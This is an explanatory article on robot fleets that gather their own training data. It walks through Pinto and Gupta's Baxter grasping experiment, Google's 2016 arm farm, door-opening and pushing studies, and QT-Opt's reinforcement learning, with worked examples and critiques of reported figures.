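# Robot fleets that gather their own training data, from Google's grasping arms to AutoRT

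## Why laboratories had robots gather their own training data

A robot fleet that gathers its own training data attempts tasks repeatedly, largely without people, while software records what each robot sensed, how it moved and whether the attempt worked. Engineers then use those records to train the program that controls the robots. Google and its sister company X ran a series of such fleets from 2016. They began with fixed arms that picked objects out of bins, then used wheeled robots in working offices. AutoRT followed in 2024, a system in which language models proposed tasks for more than 20 robots at once.

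Laboratories had robots gather their own training data because such data was scarce. Developers of language models started with an enormous stock of text that people had written for other people. They pay to clean it and train on it, but, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, they do not have to recreate every sentence by operating a machine. Training a robot requires records of what the cameras saw, what the motors did at the same moment, what the gripper touched and what happened to the object. People had not been producing such records in ordinary life, so someone has to run a robot or a simulator to create them.

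Robot datasets are far smaller than the datasets used to train language models, by two rough estimates. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), while the largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. The other estimate counts tokens, the fragments into which developers split text. The biggest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026) in *How to Train Your Robot*. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot datasets from many laboratories, holds roughly 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language-model corpus. Nobody knows whether a robot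 needs as much data as a chatbot.

The gap has since narrowed, partly because some of the data now comes from people instead of robots. In its announcement of *GEN-1* (2026), the robotics company Generalist claims half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensors. Many Chinese robot makers still call access to good training data a key bottleneck, according to a Reuters report published in The Standard as *Chinese startup DexForce trains humanoid robots using virtual data to slash costs*.

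Laboratories turned to real robots because video and simulation both fell short as sources of training data for handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, much of it showing hands at work, but software cannot yet recover precise finger and object motion from two-dimensional footage. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly but badly for handling objects, where the result depends on friction and on tiny deformations that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

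### Learning from demonstrations and learning from attempts

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. An engineer can write a policy by hand, or a computer can learn one from data. The data consists of episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task from start to finish. An episode is much more useful if it has a success label, a recorded judgement of whether the attempt succeeded.

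One way to collect episodes is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer logs the position of every joint alongside the camera video. Imitation learning then trains a policy to do what the person did whenever the sensors show a similar scene. The episodes are good because a competent person produced them, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's work, and the work is unpleasant. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, a report on China's robot-data industry, Chen relays a Beijing researcher's account of operators with fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motion, on equipment that could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set.

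Imitation also has a technical weakness, which Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) call compounding errors in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The learned policy makes a small mistake that puts the robot in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, and there it makes a bigger one. Skilled operators rarely fumble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a demonstration shows how to scrub a cup, while a failed grasp followed by a correction teaches recovery.

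In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from its own attempts rather than from demonstrations. The robot acts, software scores the result with a number called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. For grasping, the reward can be the success label, which is one if the gripper holds something and zero if not. A policy trained this way can in principle become better than any demonstrator, but it needs many attempts, a great many of which fail.

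Gathering data this way is also hard to start. A robot that moves its arm at random may never complete the task, and then every episode earns zero reward and the learner has no successes to compare with its failures. Ibarz and colleagues liken this to looking for a needle in a haystack. Their remedy is to start data collection with a scripted policy, a hand-written program that often has a low success rate. The program only has to succeed often enough that the data include both successes and failures.

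According to the same researchers, however, most robot-learning experiments up to 2020 involved a single robot and a single operator, who watched it closely, tidied the scene between episodes, stopped the robot when it did something dangerous and restarted it when it failed. With this much supervision, trial and error takes as much of a person's time as teleoperation and yields worse episodes, so it is attractive only if the robot can run unattended.

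### What a robot needs in order to practise alone

In self-supervised collection, a robot acts and labels its own attempts as successes or failures, without human annotation. To do this for days at a stretch, it must judge the outcome from its own sensors, restore the scene afterwards, and stay in a space where failures do little damage. Ibarz and colleagues, six researchers from Google, X, Stanford and Berkeley reviewing their own experiments, treat these as separate engineering problems. Their examples show that many ordinary tasks don't meet at least one of these requirements.

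Judging whether a robot's attempt succeeded is often difficult. Unlike a video game, a kitchen has no built-in score, and deciding from a camera image whether a task is complete can be a hard perception problem. For a door-opening experiment, researchers used a motion sensor to measure the angle of the door and its handle. For a walking robot, they used a motion-capture system. These instruments only work where they are installed, such as on one door in one laboratory.

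Restoring the scene, which roboticists call a reset, can be harder than the task. A robot that has screwed a cap onto a bottle must unscrew it before it can practise again, and unscrewing is another skill to learn. Pouring is even harder to undo. Cutting food, welding metal and writing with a marker are physically irreversible, so a person or another robot has to bring fresh material every time. People can do the resetting, but not for long. In one project a person kept returning a hockey puck to the spot where the robot could hit it, and in another a person carried a legged robot back each time it reached the end of a five-metre workspace. Both efforts stopped before reaching 1,000 trials because the people's backs had begun to hurt.

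Failures during training can damage a robot, because a policy that is still learning will try actions no engineer would choose. Repeated falls damage a legged robot, and jerky random motions can ruin gearboxes. The simplest protection is to allow only tolerable actions, but that would make many tasks impossible.

Picking objects out of a bin satisfies all three conditions. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) gathered more than 800,000 grasps on Google's first group of arms. After each grasp, the robot checked how far its fingers had closed. A gap of more than a centimetre meant that something was between them. This test missed thin objects, so the robot also took a picture of the bin, let go of anything it was holding, and took another. If the two pictures differed, the grasp had succeeded.

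When the gripper releases an object, it falls back among the others, usually in a new position, so the next episode can begin without a separate reset. Raised walls keep the objects within reach, and Levine and colleagues used bins with sloped sides to keep objects from getting stuck in the corners. In a typical failure, the gripper closes without catching anything. Software can reject any motion outside the volume above the bin, and a force sensor at the wrist can stop the arm when it hits something.

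Picking objects from a bin is a convenient task as well as an important one. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often chose a task, or designed the set-up around it, so that the robot could reset the scene by itself. Good results on bins are therefore weak evidence about pouring, cutting or other tasks where the robot cannot reset the scene.

### Fifty thousand tries on one robot

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University made the approach look practical. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) wanted a network that could look at an unfamiliar object and pick a place to grip it. They saw two problems with human labels. Most objects can be grasped in too many ways for anyone to mark them all, so a spot the annotator left unmarked may still be a good one. People also label by meaning, and tend to mark the handle of a cup when the robot could grip it just as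 well elsewhere. The largest vision-based grasping dataset at the time had only about 1,000 images, each of a single object.

Pinto and Gupta used a Baxter, a two-armed research robot, with a standard two-finger gripper and a depth camera on its head. In the original paper, the robot worked at an open table, although Ibarz and colleagues later described the work as confined to a walled bin. Objects sometimes bounced or rolled away when the robot dropped them, so Pinto and Gupta put enough on the table that there was always something left to grasp. People switched the robot on and put out the objects, and otherwise left it to run for 8 to 10 hours a day.

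Each try followed the same script. Software compared the camera image with one of the empty table to find regions that contained objects, and chose one region at random. The arm moved to 25 cm above it. The software then picked a random grasp point within the region and a random gripper angle, and the arm went down, closed its fingers and lifted by 20 cm. The gripper's force sensor supplied the success label. This crude scripted policy succeeded in 3,245 of 40,287 random tries, or 8.05%.

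From these tries Pinto and Gupta trained a neural network that took a small patch of the image and returned 18 scores, one for each gripper angle from 0° to 170° in steps of 10°. Each score estimated whether a grasp at the centre of the patch, at that angle, would hold. A single try tests only one angle, so training adjusted only the corresponding score and left the other 17 alone. To act, the robot scored many patches and took the best combination of place and angle. (Strictly, this is neither imitation nor reinforcement learning. The robot makes one decision per episode, and the network learns to predict its outcome.)

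They then used the network to guide the robot's practice. For each new try, the network scored 800 random patches at all 18 angles, and the robot sampled from those 14,400 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. Success rose to 38.41% over 7,307 tries. The failures were useful too, because they were now grasps that the network had wrongly rated as good. Pinto and Gupta found that about 2,000 network-guided tries improved the network more than 20,000 random ones had. Including the random tries and a test set of nearly 3,000 more, the robot made 50,567 tries in 700 hours of operation.

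The final network correctly predicted whether a grasp had succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 62% for the best hand-written rule. The test set contained equal numbers of recorded successes and failures, all with objects absent from the training data. In physical trials, the Baxter robot lifted novel objects in 66% of attempts and familiar ones in 73%.

The robot achieved that 66% with test objects presented one at a time, while the random tries, with their 8% success rate, took place in clutter. A separate test allows a fairer comparison. In it, the robot cleared a pile of ten objects in 26 attempts on average, or about 38% per attempt. That is almost exactly the rate during the later practice and nearly five times the random rate.

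Two of the paper's side results complicate the case for having robots gather ever more data. Starting from a network that had already learned to classify internet photographs raised accuracy from 64.6% to 76.9%, so some of the useful knowledge did not have to come from the robot's own tries. Accuracy also climbed steeply up to about 20,000 tries but only slowly after that. Experiments with one Baxter could not show whether this slowdown was true of grasping in general or only of this network, which chose a grasp from one still image and then carried it out without using further images.

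### The arithmetic of parallel robots

The Baxter made 50,000 tries in 700 hours, or about 71 an hour. At that pace, one robot running continuously would need about 11,200 hours, or 467 days, to make the 800,000 grasps in Google's dataset. At nine hours a day, roughly the Baxter's schedule, it would need almost three and a half years, and its gripper would probably not last. Fourteen robots running around the clock would finish in 33 days.

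That estimate is a little low for a fleet of single arms, because the Baxter used both of its arms to collect data. If each arm works at half the Baxter's pace, 14 arms need about 67 days. Either way, a project that would have outlasted most research grants takes the fleet one or two months.

Running robots in parallel does not reduce the total number of robot-hours. If every robot needed its own minder, 14 robots would still require 11,200 hours of human supervision, which is more than five years of 40-hour weeks for one person. Adding robots shortens the time needed to collect the data, but labor costs fall only if the robots can evaluate their attempts, reset and fail safely on their own.

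## Google's first grasping farm, 2016

Google's first group of robots was an arm farm, a room of fixed robot arms that repeat one task in parallel and pool their data. Levine and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time for about two months and recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts. Each arm had seven joints and worked over a metal bin of household and office objects between 4 and 20 cm long. Its two-finger gripper flexed slightly, which helped it hold oddly shaped objects but let objects slip. A camera behind the arm pointed over it into the bin.

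People switched the system on and replaced the objects from time to time. Levine and colleagues count this as the only human intervention in the data collection, although they thank three people for helping to maintain the robots. They don't say how many hours the maintenance took.

*Deep Learning for Robots*, Google's announcement of the work (Levine, 2016), puts the total at about 3,000 robot-hours. That comes to roughly 270 attempts an hour for each arm, or one every 13 or 14 seconds. The Baxter at Carnegie Mellon made about 71 an hour with its two arms. Six arms running day and night for two months would have logged more than 8,600 hours, so either the arms were idle most of the time or Levine counted only the hours they spent grasping.

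The arms labelled their own attempts by checking the gap between the fingers against a 1 cm threshold and by comparing pictures of the bin taken before and after the gripper opened. Levine and colleagues report that the two pictures were usually identical after a miss, which suggests that a few labels were wrong.

### Predicting whether a grasp will work

Levine and colleagues wanted the arm to keep using camera images during a grasp, unlike the Baxter, and to correct its motion on the way down. They trained a neural network, g(I, v), that takes a camera image I and a proposed gripper motion v. It returns the probability that the gripper will grasp an object if it makes that motion and then closes.

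The motion v consists of five numbers. Three give the distance to move in each direction, and the other two give the sine and cosine of the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. (The gripper always pointed straight down.) The network also received a picture of the bin taken before the attempt, when the arm was not blocking the view.

Each grasp attempt of T steps produced T training samples. At each step, the software saved the current image and the gripper's position. At the last step, the gripper closed and the robot recorded whether the grasp succeeded. The software then paired each saved image with the motion from the gripper's position at that moment to its final position, and labeled every pair with the outcome of the whole attempt.

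Suppose the gripper starts 10 cm to the left of where it will eventually close. It moves 6 cm to the right, then another 4 cm, closes, and catches a sponge. This attempt has three steps and gives three samples:

- the image at the start, a motion of 10 cm to the right, success
- the image after the first move, a motion of 4 cm to the right, success
- the image just before closing, no motion, success

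From samples like the last one, the network learns to predict what will happen if the gripper closes where it is.

This labelling method treats two short moves as equivalent to one long move to the same place. They are not quite equivalent, because the gripper may knock objects about on the way, but Levine and colleagues found that the approximation worked well in practice. It also made training simpler, because every sample had a fixed label. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the target for each step depends on the network's own estimate of what will happen next, and training can become unstable as those estimates shift.

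The drawback is that the method cannot credit a push for making a later grasp easier. Google's later QT-Opt system, which did use full reinforcement learning, raised grasp success from 78% to 96% with less data, according to Bai (2019) in *Learning to Grasp Using Simulation*.

### Choosing a motion

The network only scores motions, so the robot needs a way to find one with a high score. It could score a batch of random motions and pick the best. Levine and colleagues got better results from the cross-entropy method, a search that starts with scattered guesses and narrows them over several rounds.

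In each round, the software draws 64 candidate motions from a bell curve, and the network scores them. The first curve is centred on the gripper's current position. The software uses the average and spread of the best 6 motions to define the curve for the next round. After three rounds, it takes the best motion it has found.

This example of one round uses invented numbers and considers only sideways motion. A tape dispenser sits about 6 cm to the right. The bell curve starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so most of the 64 candidates fall within 20 cm to either side. The six candidates with the highest scores are moves of 4, 5, 5.8, 6.2, 7 and 8 cm to the right, with predicted chances of success between 0.58 and 0.72. Their average is 6 cm and their standard deviation is about 1.3 cm. In the next round, roughly two-thirds of the new candidates will lie between 4.7 and 7.3 cm, so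 the software can compare small differences in where the fingers would land on the dispenser. The real search varied the gripper's position and rotation together.

Each three-round search required 192 scores. The controller ran this search two to five times a second, each time with a new image. If an object rolled away or the arm missed its target slightly, the next search started from the new situation.

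Two hand-written rules decided when to close the gripper and when to lift it. Both compare the network's score for closing immediately with its score for the best motion it has found:

- If closing now scores more than 90% as high as the best motion, the gripper closes.
- If closing now scores 50% as high or less, the gripper rises above the objects and travels to the new place from there.
- Anywhere in between, the gripper makes the motion without the extra lift.

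For example, suppose the best motion has a predicted success of 0.80. If closing now scores 0.74, the ratio is 0.93 and the gripper closes. If closing now scores 0.30, the ratio is 0.38, so the gripper is probably in the wrong part of the bin and would hit other objects if it stayed low. The software then raises the gripper, choosing a height between 4 and 10 cm at random. Because the rules use a ratio, the gripper can close on a poor grasp when every alternative looks equally poor. Levine and colleagues call the rules somewhat ad hoc but found them effective in heavy clutter.

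The search also made limits simple to enforce. The software discarded any candidate motion that would end outside the workspace or turn the gripper by more than 180°, and the same filter can enforce the limits of the arm's joints. The edges of the workspace were set by moving the arm into each corner and recording the coordinates. Even a badly trained network therefore could not choose a grasp outside the bin. The workspace limit applied only to where a motion ended, so the gripper could still hit objects along the way.

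### From random grasps to trained ones

Data collection began without a trained network. In each attempt, the arm made one random motion and then closed its gripper. These attempts succeeded 10 to 30% of the time, depending on the objects in the bin, and eventually made up about half of the dataset.

For the other half, the arms used the latest network, trained on everything collected so far. Levine and colleagues updated the network four times and raised the number of steps per attempt from 2 to 10, so that later attempts included more corrections. One decision in ten remained random, so that the arms also made moves the network would not have chosen. By the end, about 70% of attempts succeeded even with this randomness.

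In Google's announcement, Levine describes a daily cycle, in which each day's attempts were used to train a network that ran on the robots the next day. But the paper, which is more detailed, reports four updates in two months, so the arms must have gathered data with the same network for weeks at a time.

### How well the arms grasped

Levine and colleagues tested the arm on objects that were absent from training, including heavy staplers, flat sticky notes and translucent items. In one test, the arm made 100 attempts and returned each object to the bin after lifting it. An arm could do well on this test by repeatedly picking up the same easy objects, so in another test it removed each object it picked up. The researchers ran that test four times and measured failures over the first 10, 20 and 30 attempts.

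They compared their method with three others. The first moved at random. The second was a hand-designed program that used a depth camera to separate the objects in the pile and placed the fingers along the longer sides of one. The third, which they call open loop, used the same network design and training data but chose a grasp from a single image and carried it out without looking again, much as the Baxter had.

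| Failure rate | First 10, objects removed | First 20, objects removed | First 30, objects removed | 100 attempts, objects returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 35% |
| Open loop | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Continuous correction | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |

The comparison with the open-loop method is the most informative because both methods learned from the same 800,000 attempts. Continuous correction cut failures by about half, so much of the improvement over the Baxter's approach came from looking again during the grasp rather than from having more data. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain, since the 10% failure rate, for instance, is based on four failures in 40 attempts.

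The hand-designed program's camera sat about a metre from the table and could not pick out the small, flat objects that remained as the bin emptied. The percentages imply that the program failed in 33 of its last 40 attempts. Levine and colleagues note that many practical systems avoid this problem with a camera on the wrist, so their result does not show that learning beat the best hand-designed grasping of the time.

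The arms also learned a grip that nobody had programmed. They gripped hard objects with a finger on either side, but often pushed one finger into the middle of sponges and paper tissues and pinched.

To test how much dataset size mattered, Levine and colleagues retrained the network on only the earliest attempts. With the first eighth of the data, it failed in 47.5% of the first 30 picks. The rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the data, 25.0% with half and 17.5% with all of it. On the Baxter, improvement had slowed after about 20,000 tries, but Levine's network was still improving at several hundred thousand.

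However, the later attempts were also longer and mostly succeeded, unlike the short early ones, which mostly failed. The second half of the attempts contributed about 2 million of the 2.9 million training images. This test therefore cannot separate the benefit of more attempts from the benefit of better ones, and 800,000 random grasps might have helped much less.

### Worn fingers and misaligned cameras

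The arms started with identical hardware, but their gripper fingers wore down unevenly over the months and ended up with visibly different shapes. The cameras sat at slightly different angles, and the lighting and bin position varied from one station to the next.

Differences like these would normally cause problems, because a robot that plans a grasp from one image needs the exact position of its camera relative to its arm, and an engineer has to measure this for each robot. Levine and colleagues gave the network each motion relative to the arm but not the camera's position, so it had to find the gripper in the image and work out where a motion would take it. With up to 14 cameras in different places, no single adjustment for camera position fitted all the data, so the network had to learn a relationship between gripper and object that held for every station. The robot corrected its motion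 repeatedly during the grasp, which took care of the small errors that remained.

This explanation is plausible, but Levine and colleagues did not train a network on one arm's data for comparison, so they did not measure how much the variation helped. They also expected that, even with this variation, the network would not readily work on a very different robot. It would probably do badly on shelves or in narrow spaces too, because every training grasp took place on a flat surface.

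In a later version of the paper, Levine and colleagues added an experiment in which eight robots of another type made more than 900,000 grasp attempts. They found that combining data from different robots made grasping more reliable, so data from one type of arm could still be useful after a laboratory replaced its hardware.

### Opening doors and pushing objects

Google and X also had multiple robots learn to open doors, and one of these experiments tested the value of variety more directly. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016), four arms practised on separate doors while a central server trained one policy from all their experience. A person first guided each arm through the motion by hand. A sensor on each handle then measured how close the arm had come to opening the door, and the team changed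 the doors' positions as practice went on.

The resulting policy opened a door with an unfamiliar handle in most of the positions tested, on all four arms. When Yahya and colleagues moved one camera by 4 or 5 cm, the policy still succeeded in just over half of its trials. A policy trained on one arm and one door failed both tests. Training with more doors and robots evidently helped, but the benefit of the extra doors can't be separated from that of the extra robots in this experiment.

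In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) trained robot arms without demonstrations. Two arms sharing their experience learned to pull open a door in about 2.5 hours, and the final policy succeeded in all 20 trials. One arm alone needed well over 4 hours. The reward gave partial credit for moving closer to the handle and for opening the door part of the way, and Gu and colleagues expected learning to be much harder with only a success label. The perfect score applies to a single door that stayed in the same position throughout.

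Extra arms helped less when the task was simply to reach a point in space. Two arms learned faster than one, but four gave little further improvement.

To keep an untrained policy from doing damage, Gu and colleagues limited each joint's speed and range and confined the end of the arm to an imaginary sphere. If a command would have moved the end of the arm outside the sphere, software redirected the motion along the surface and slightly inward. These limits were enough when the arm touched nothing, but for tasks involving contact the team needed additional safety rules, which it does not describe.

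Data from pushing objects needed no success label. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next frames of video from the current view and the robot's planned motion, and the recorded video showed whether the prediction was right. Ten arms recorded about 59,000 pushes and 1.5 million frames, or about 42 hours of video at ten frames a second.

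Random pushing would have piled the objects against the walls of the bin, so Finn and colleagues programmed some motions to sweep from the edge towards the middle. These sweeps reset the scene as part of the practice, but people still had to swap the objects after about 4,000 pushes.

The network's predictions were plausible for about a second ahead, then became increasingly blurred. Even so, *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes a prototype that could use such predictions to move objects. A person clicked on an object in the camera image and then on a destination, and the robot used its predictions of how the pixels would move to push the object there.

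## QT-Opt: reinforcement learning on seven arms, 2018

Google's 2016 arms always went for the grasp with the best predicted chance of success, a strategy researchers call greedy. Greedy grasping works badly when, for example, wooden blocks are packed so tightly that the fingers cannot get between them. Every grasp is then likely to fail, and the useful move is to push one block away from the rest, even though the push picks nothing up. Irpan and Pastor (2018), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give this push as an example of what the earlier method could not plan. Closing the gripper also ended the attempt, so the arm could not let go of a poor grip and try again.

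Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues treated grasping as a full reinforcement-learning problem in *QT-Opt* (2018). They trained a network to estimate how well the rest of an attempt would go after each possible move, so a push could score highly because it enabled a later grasp.

### Scoring a whole attempt

An attempt lasts at most 20 steps. At each step, the software chooses the next move based on the state, which consists of a colour image from a camera over the arm's shoulder, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the gripper's height above the bottom of the bin.

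The software then chooses an action, which describes the gripper's motion with five numbers, as in 2016. The action can also open the fingers, close them or end the attempt, so the policy has to learn when to do each.

The reward is 1 if the attempt ends with an object in the gripper above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. Each step before the last carries a penalty of 0.05, to encourage quick grasps. The robot gets no partial credit for getting close to an object, unlike in the door-opening experiments of Gu and colleagues.

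The network learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible until the attempt ends. Later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

Suppose the best immediate grasp in a tight pile of blocks has a Q-value of 0.20. A push would earn nothing now, but would lead to a state in which the best action has a value of 0.80. The push is therefore worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.67, and the robot pushes. (These numbers are invented.)

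Some of these design choices made a large difference on the real arms. In tests with a fixed set of recorded attempts, a policy that received only the camera image succeeded 53% of the time. Adding the gripper's status raised this to 58%, and adding its height as well raised it to 70%. The penalty for each step raised the image-only policy's success rate from 53% to 63%. When Kalashnikov and colleagues instead tried to encourage speed by lowering the discount to 0.7, success fell to 28%.

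### Calculating the training targets

Nobody knows the true Q-value of a move, so the software has to estimate a target for each recorded step. The record contains the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. If the attempt ended there, the target is simply the reward. Otherwise it is:

target = r + 0.9 × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Training moves Q(s, a) a little towards the result, called a Bellman target. Over many updates, the value of a successful lift spreads backwards one step at a time, eventually reaching a push that made the lift possible.

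The survey *Grasp Learning* (2022) describes this as the main difference from the 2016 method, which labelled every step with the final outcome of the attempt. If the robot pushes a block free and then fails to grasp it, the 2016 method counts every step as a failure, including the push. QT-Opt bases the target for the push on the best move available afterwards, so the push can still receive a high value if the network has learned from other attempts that a free block is easy to grasp.

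The drawback is that V(s′) comes from the network's own estimates. The software looks for the action with the highest estimate, which is often one whose value the network has overestimated. The error then enters the target for the previous step and spreads from there.

To limit this, Kalashnikov and colleagues calculated targets with two lagged copies of the network. The first, Q₁, is a running average of the network's recent versions. The second, Q₂, is the same average from about 6,000 training updates earlier. The software uses Q₁ to find the best action a′ in the next state, scores that action with both copies, and keeps the lower score:

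V(s′) = the lower of Q₁(s′, a′) and Q₂(s′, a′)

For example, say the gripper moves towards a sponge and the attempt continues, so the reward is −0.05. In the next state, Q₁ gives its highest score, 0.74, to closing the fingers, and Q₂ gives that action 0.68. The target for the original move uses the lower score, so it is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.562. If the network currently gives that move 0.60, training will lower the estimate slightly. With the higher score, the target would have been 0.616, and training would have raised the estimate.

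Taking the lower score raised success on the real arms from 63% to 81%, using the same recorded attempts. It made little difference in a simulation where 60 virtual robots kept supplying new data. Kalashnikov and colleagues conclude that the choice matters mostly when training on old data. That makes sense, because a robot that is still practising will try an overrated move and fail, which gives the network a correction it doesn't get from old recordings alone.

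### Why search replaced a second network

In a video game with only a few buttons, software can easily score every action and pick the best one. It cannot do this for a gripper, which can move any distance in any direction.

A common solution is to train a second network, called an actor, to output the action that gives the Q-function its highest value. But training the two together is notoriously unstable. Researchers can often repeat the training many times until they find settings that work, but that would have been impractical at this scale.

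Another solution is to restrict the Q-function to a single peak, so that software can calculate the maximum directly. This works poorly for a bin of objects, where the function needs several peaks. Moves towards any of the objects may have high values, while moves towards the gaps between them have low ones.

Kalashnikov and colleagues therefore trained only the Q-function and searched for good actions with the cross-entropy method, as Levine and colleagues had in 2016. They ran two rounds instead of three, with 64 candidates in each. The arms used this search to choose their moves, and the training software used it to find a′ for every target. Finding a′ required scoring 128 candidates per target, whereas an actor would have proposed an action immediately.

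### The data system

At full speed, the system made 40 training updates a second, each using 32 recorded steps. If every one of those steps needed a new target, the searches would require about 164,000 scores a second. The team moved this work onto separate computers:

1. The robots send their recorded steps to a replay buffer, a shared store of recent data. Other programs read old attempts from disk and add them in the same way.
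2. About 1,000 jobs take steps from the buffer, search for the best next action, calculate the targets and put the results in a second buffer.
3. Ten training workers, each with a graphics processor, draw steps from the second buffer at random and use them to update the network.
4. During live training, the arms receive a new version of the network every ten minutes.

The old attempts took up four terabytes on disk, but the replay buffer could hold only 300,000 steps at a time. At least 100 programs had to keep refilling it, because with fewer, it would have contained too many similar consecutive attempts.

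The 1,000 jobs loaded new copies of the network at different times, so the targets came from slightly different versions. Kalashnikov and colleagues suspected that this stabilized training by averaging out some of the errors, but they did not test this separately.

Training took up to 15 million updates, or just over four days at full speed. A run of that length processed 480 million recorded steps, counting repeats. The dataset contained at most 11.6 million steps, which assumes every attempt lasted the full 20, so the run used each step more than 40 times on average.

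### Old data and fresh data

QT-Opt can reuse data this heavily because it can learn from off-policy data, which is experience gathered by earlier or different policies. An on-policy method can use only data from the latest policy, so the robots must keep collecting more as training proceeds. For QT-Opt, that would have meant presenting the arms with a wide range of objects again after every update. According to Ibarz and colleagues, off-policy methods generally need about a tenth as much data as on-policy ones.

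Kalashnikov and colleagues showed in simulation that old data is much more useful when it is varied. They collected one dataset with a scripted policy and another with a partly trained QT-Opt policy. Both policies succeeded about 30% of the time. A new policy trained on 300,000 steps from the scripted policy reached 20% success, and one trained on 300,000 steps from the partly trained policy reached 37%. A policy trained on 150,000 steps from each reached 86%.

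The script nearly always moved the gripper down at the start of an attempt and up at the end, so its data contained little evidence about what happens if the gripper moves up early or sideways near the bottom. The partly trained policy often made these mistakes, and its attempts supplied the missing data.

In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019), Bodnar, Li and colleagues trained QT-Opt and two variants in simulation on grasp attempts by a nearly optimal policy, which succeeded 89% of the time. None of the three learned to grasp reasonably well. All three did much better with data from a scripted policy that succeeded only 46% of the time. A fleet that records mostly successes may produce worse training data than one that fails about half the time, at least for this kind of learning.

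### Four months of grasping

Seven KUKA industrial arms, each with seven joints and a two-finger gripper, collected the real-world data. Each arm worked over a bin containing 4 to 10 objects. People changed the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and at weekends. The arms handled more than 1,000 different objects over the project.

The team started with a scripted policy that chose a random spot above the bin, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted. This succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. (One appendix instead has the real arms starting with a grasping model based on the 2016 method. In simulation, either start led to the same final performance.)

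Once the learned policy reached 50% success, the arms switched to it but still chose one action in five at random. Most of these random actions moved or turned the gripper, and the rest opened it, closed it, or ended the attempt early.

The arms labelled their attempts by comparing pictures of the bin taken before and after the gripper opened, as in 2016. This comparison could miss small objects. The researchers checked 28 recorded failures of the final policy and found that 3 were successful grasps.

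During training, the software varied each image's brightness and colours. It also cropped each image at a slightly different place to keep the network from relying on an exact camera position.

The stated running time is hard to believe. Kalashnikov and colleagues report 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot-hours, or one every five seconds per arm. In that time, an arm would have had to make up to 20 moves, stopping before each new image, and then drop the object and take two pictures. The 2016 arms made at most ten moves per grasp and took 13 or 14 seconds. In *Thinking While Moving* (2020), Xiao, Jang and colleagues timed a QT-Opt policy on a real seven-jointed arm and found that its attempts took 22.6 seconds on average, not counting set-up and teardown.

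The appendices do not resolve the discrepancy. They repeat the figure of 800 robot-hours and give 440 robot-hours for the first 320,000 grasps, which also works out to five seconds each. The number of grasps is probably right, since the public catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 580,392 recorded attempts.

The figure of 800 robot-hours is more doubtful. Spread over seven arms and four months, it would mean that each arm worked for less than an hour a day, which does not fit with running them at night and at weekends. If the seven arms instead ran together for 800 hours, the total would be 5,600 robot-hours and each grasp would have taken about 35 seconds, which is plausible but only a guess. Google Research's *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, about a later project, gives 9,600 robot-hours for 57 days on seven robots, so the team on that project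 did count each robot's hours separately. The 800 hours are therefore a poor basis for claiming that QT-Opt needed less robot time than the 3,000 hours Levine reported in 2016.

### How well the arms grasped

Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the policies on objects not used in training. In the main test, each of the seven arms made 102 attempts. After lifting an object, the arm dropped it back into the bin. In the bin-emptying test, one arm had 30 attempts to remove 28 objects, and the team repeated this five times. For comparison, they ran the 2016 method on the same tests, training it once on its original data and once on data from the seven arms.

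| Success rate | Objects returned | First 10, objects removed | First 20, objects removed | First 30, objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, 580,000 off-policy and 28,000 on-policy grasps | 96% | 88% | 88% | 76% |
| 2016 method, 900,000 of its own grasps | 78% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| QT-Opt, 580,000 off-policy grasps only | 87% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2016 method, 400,000 grasps from the seven arms | 67% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

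The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained on off-policy data from the seven arms. QT-Opt scored 87% and the 2016 method scored 67%, though their data was not identical because the 2016 method could not use attempts in which the gripper never closed. But when QT-Opt was trained on only the first 320,000 grasps, it still reached 78%, the same as the 2016 method with 900,000.

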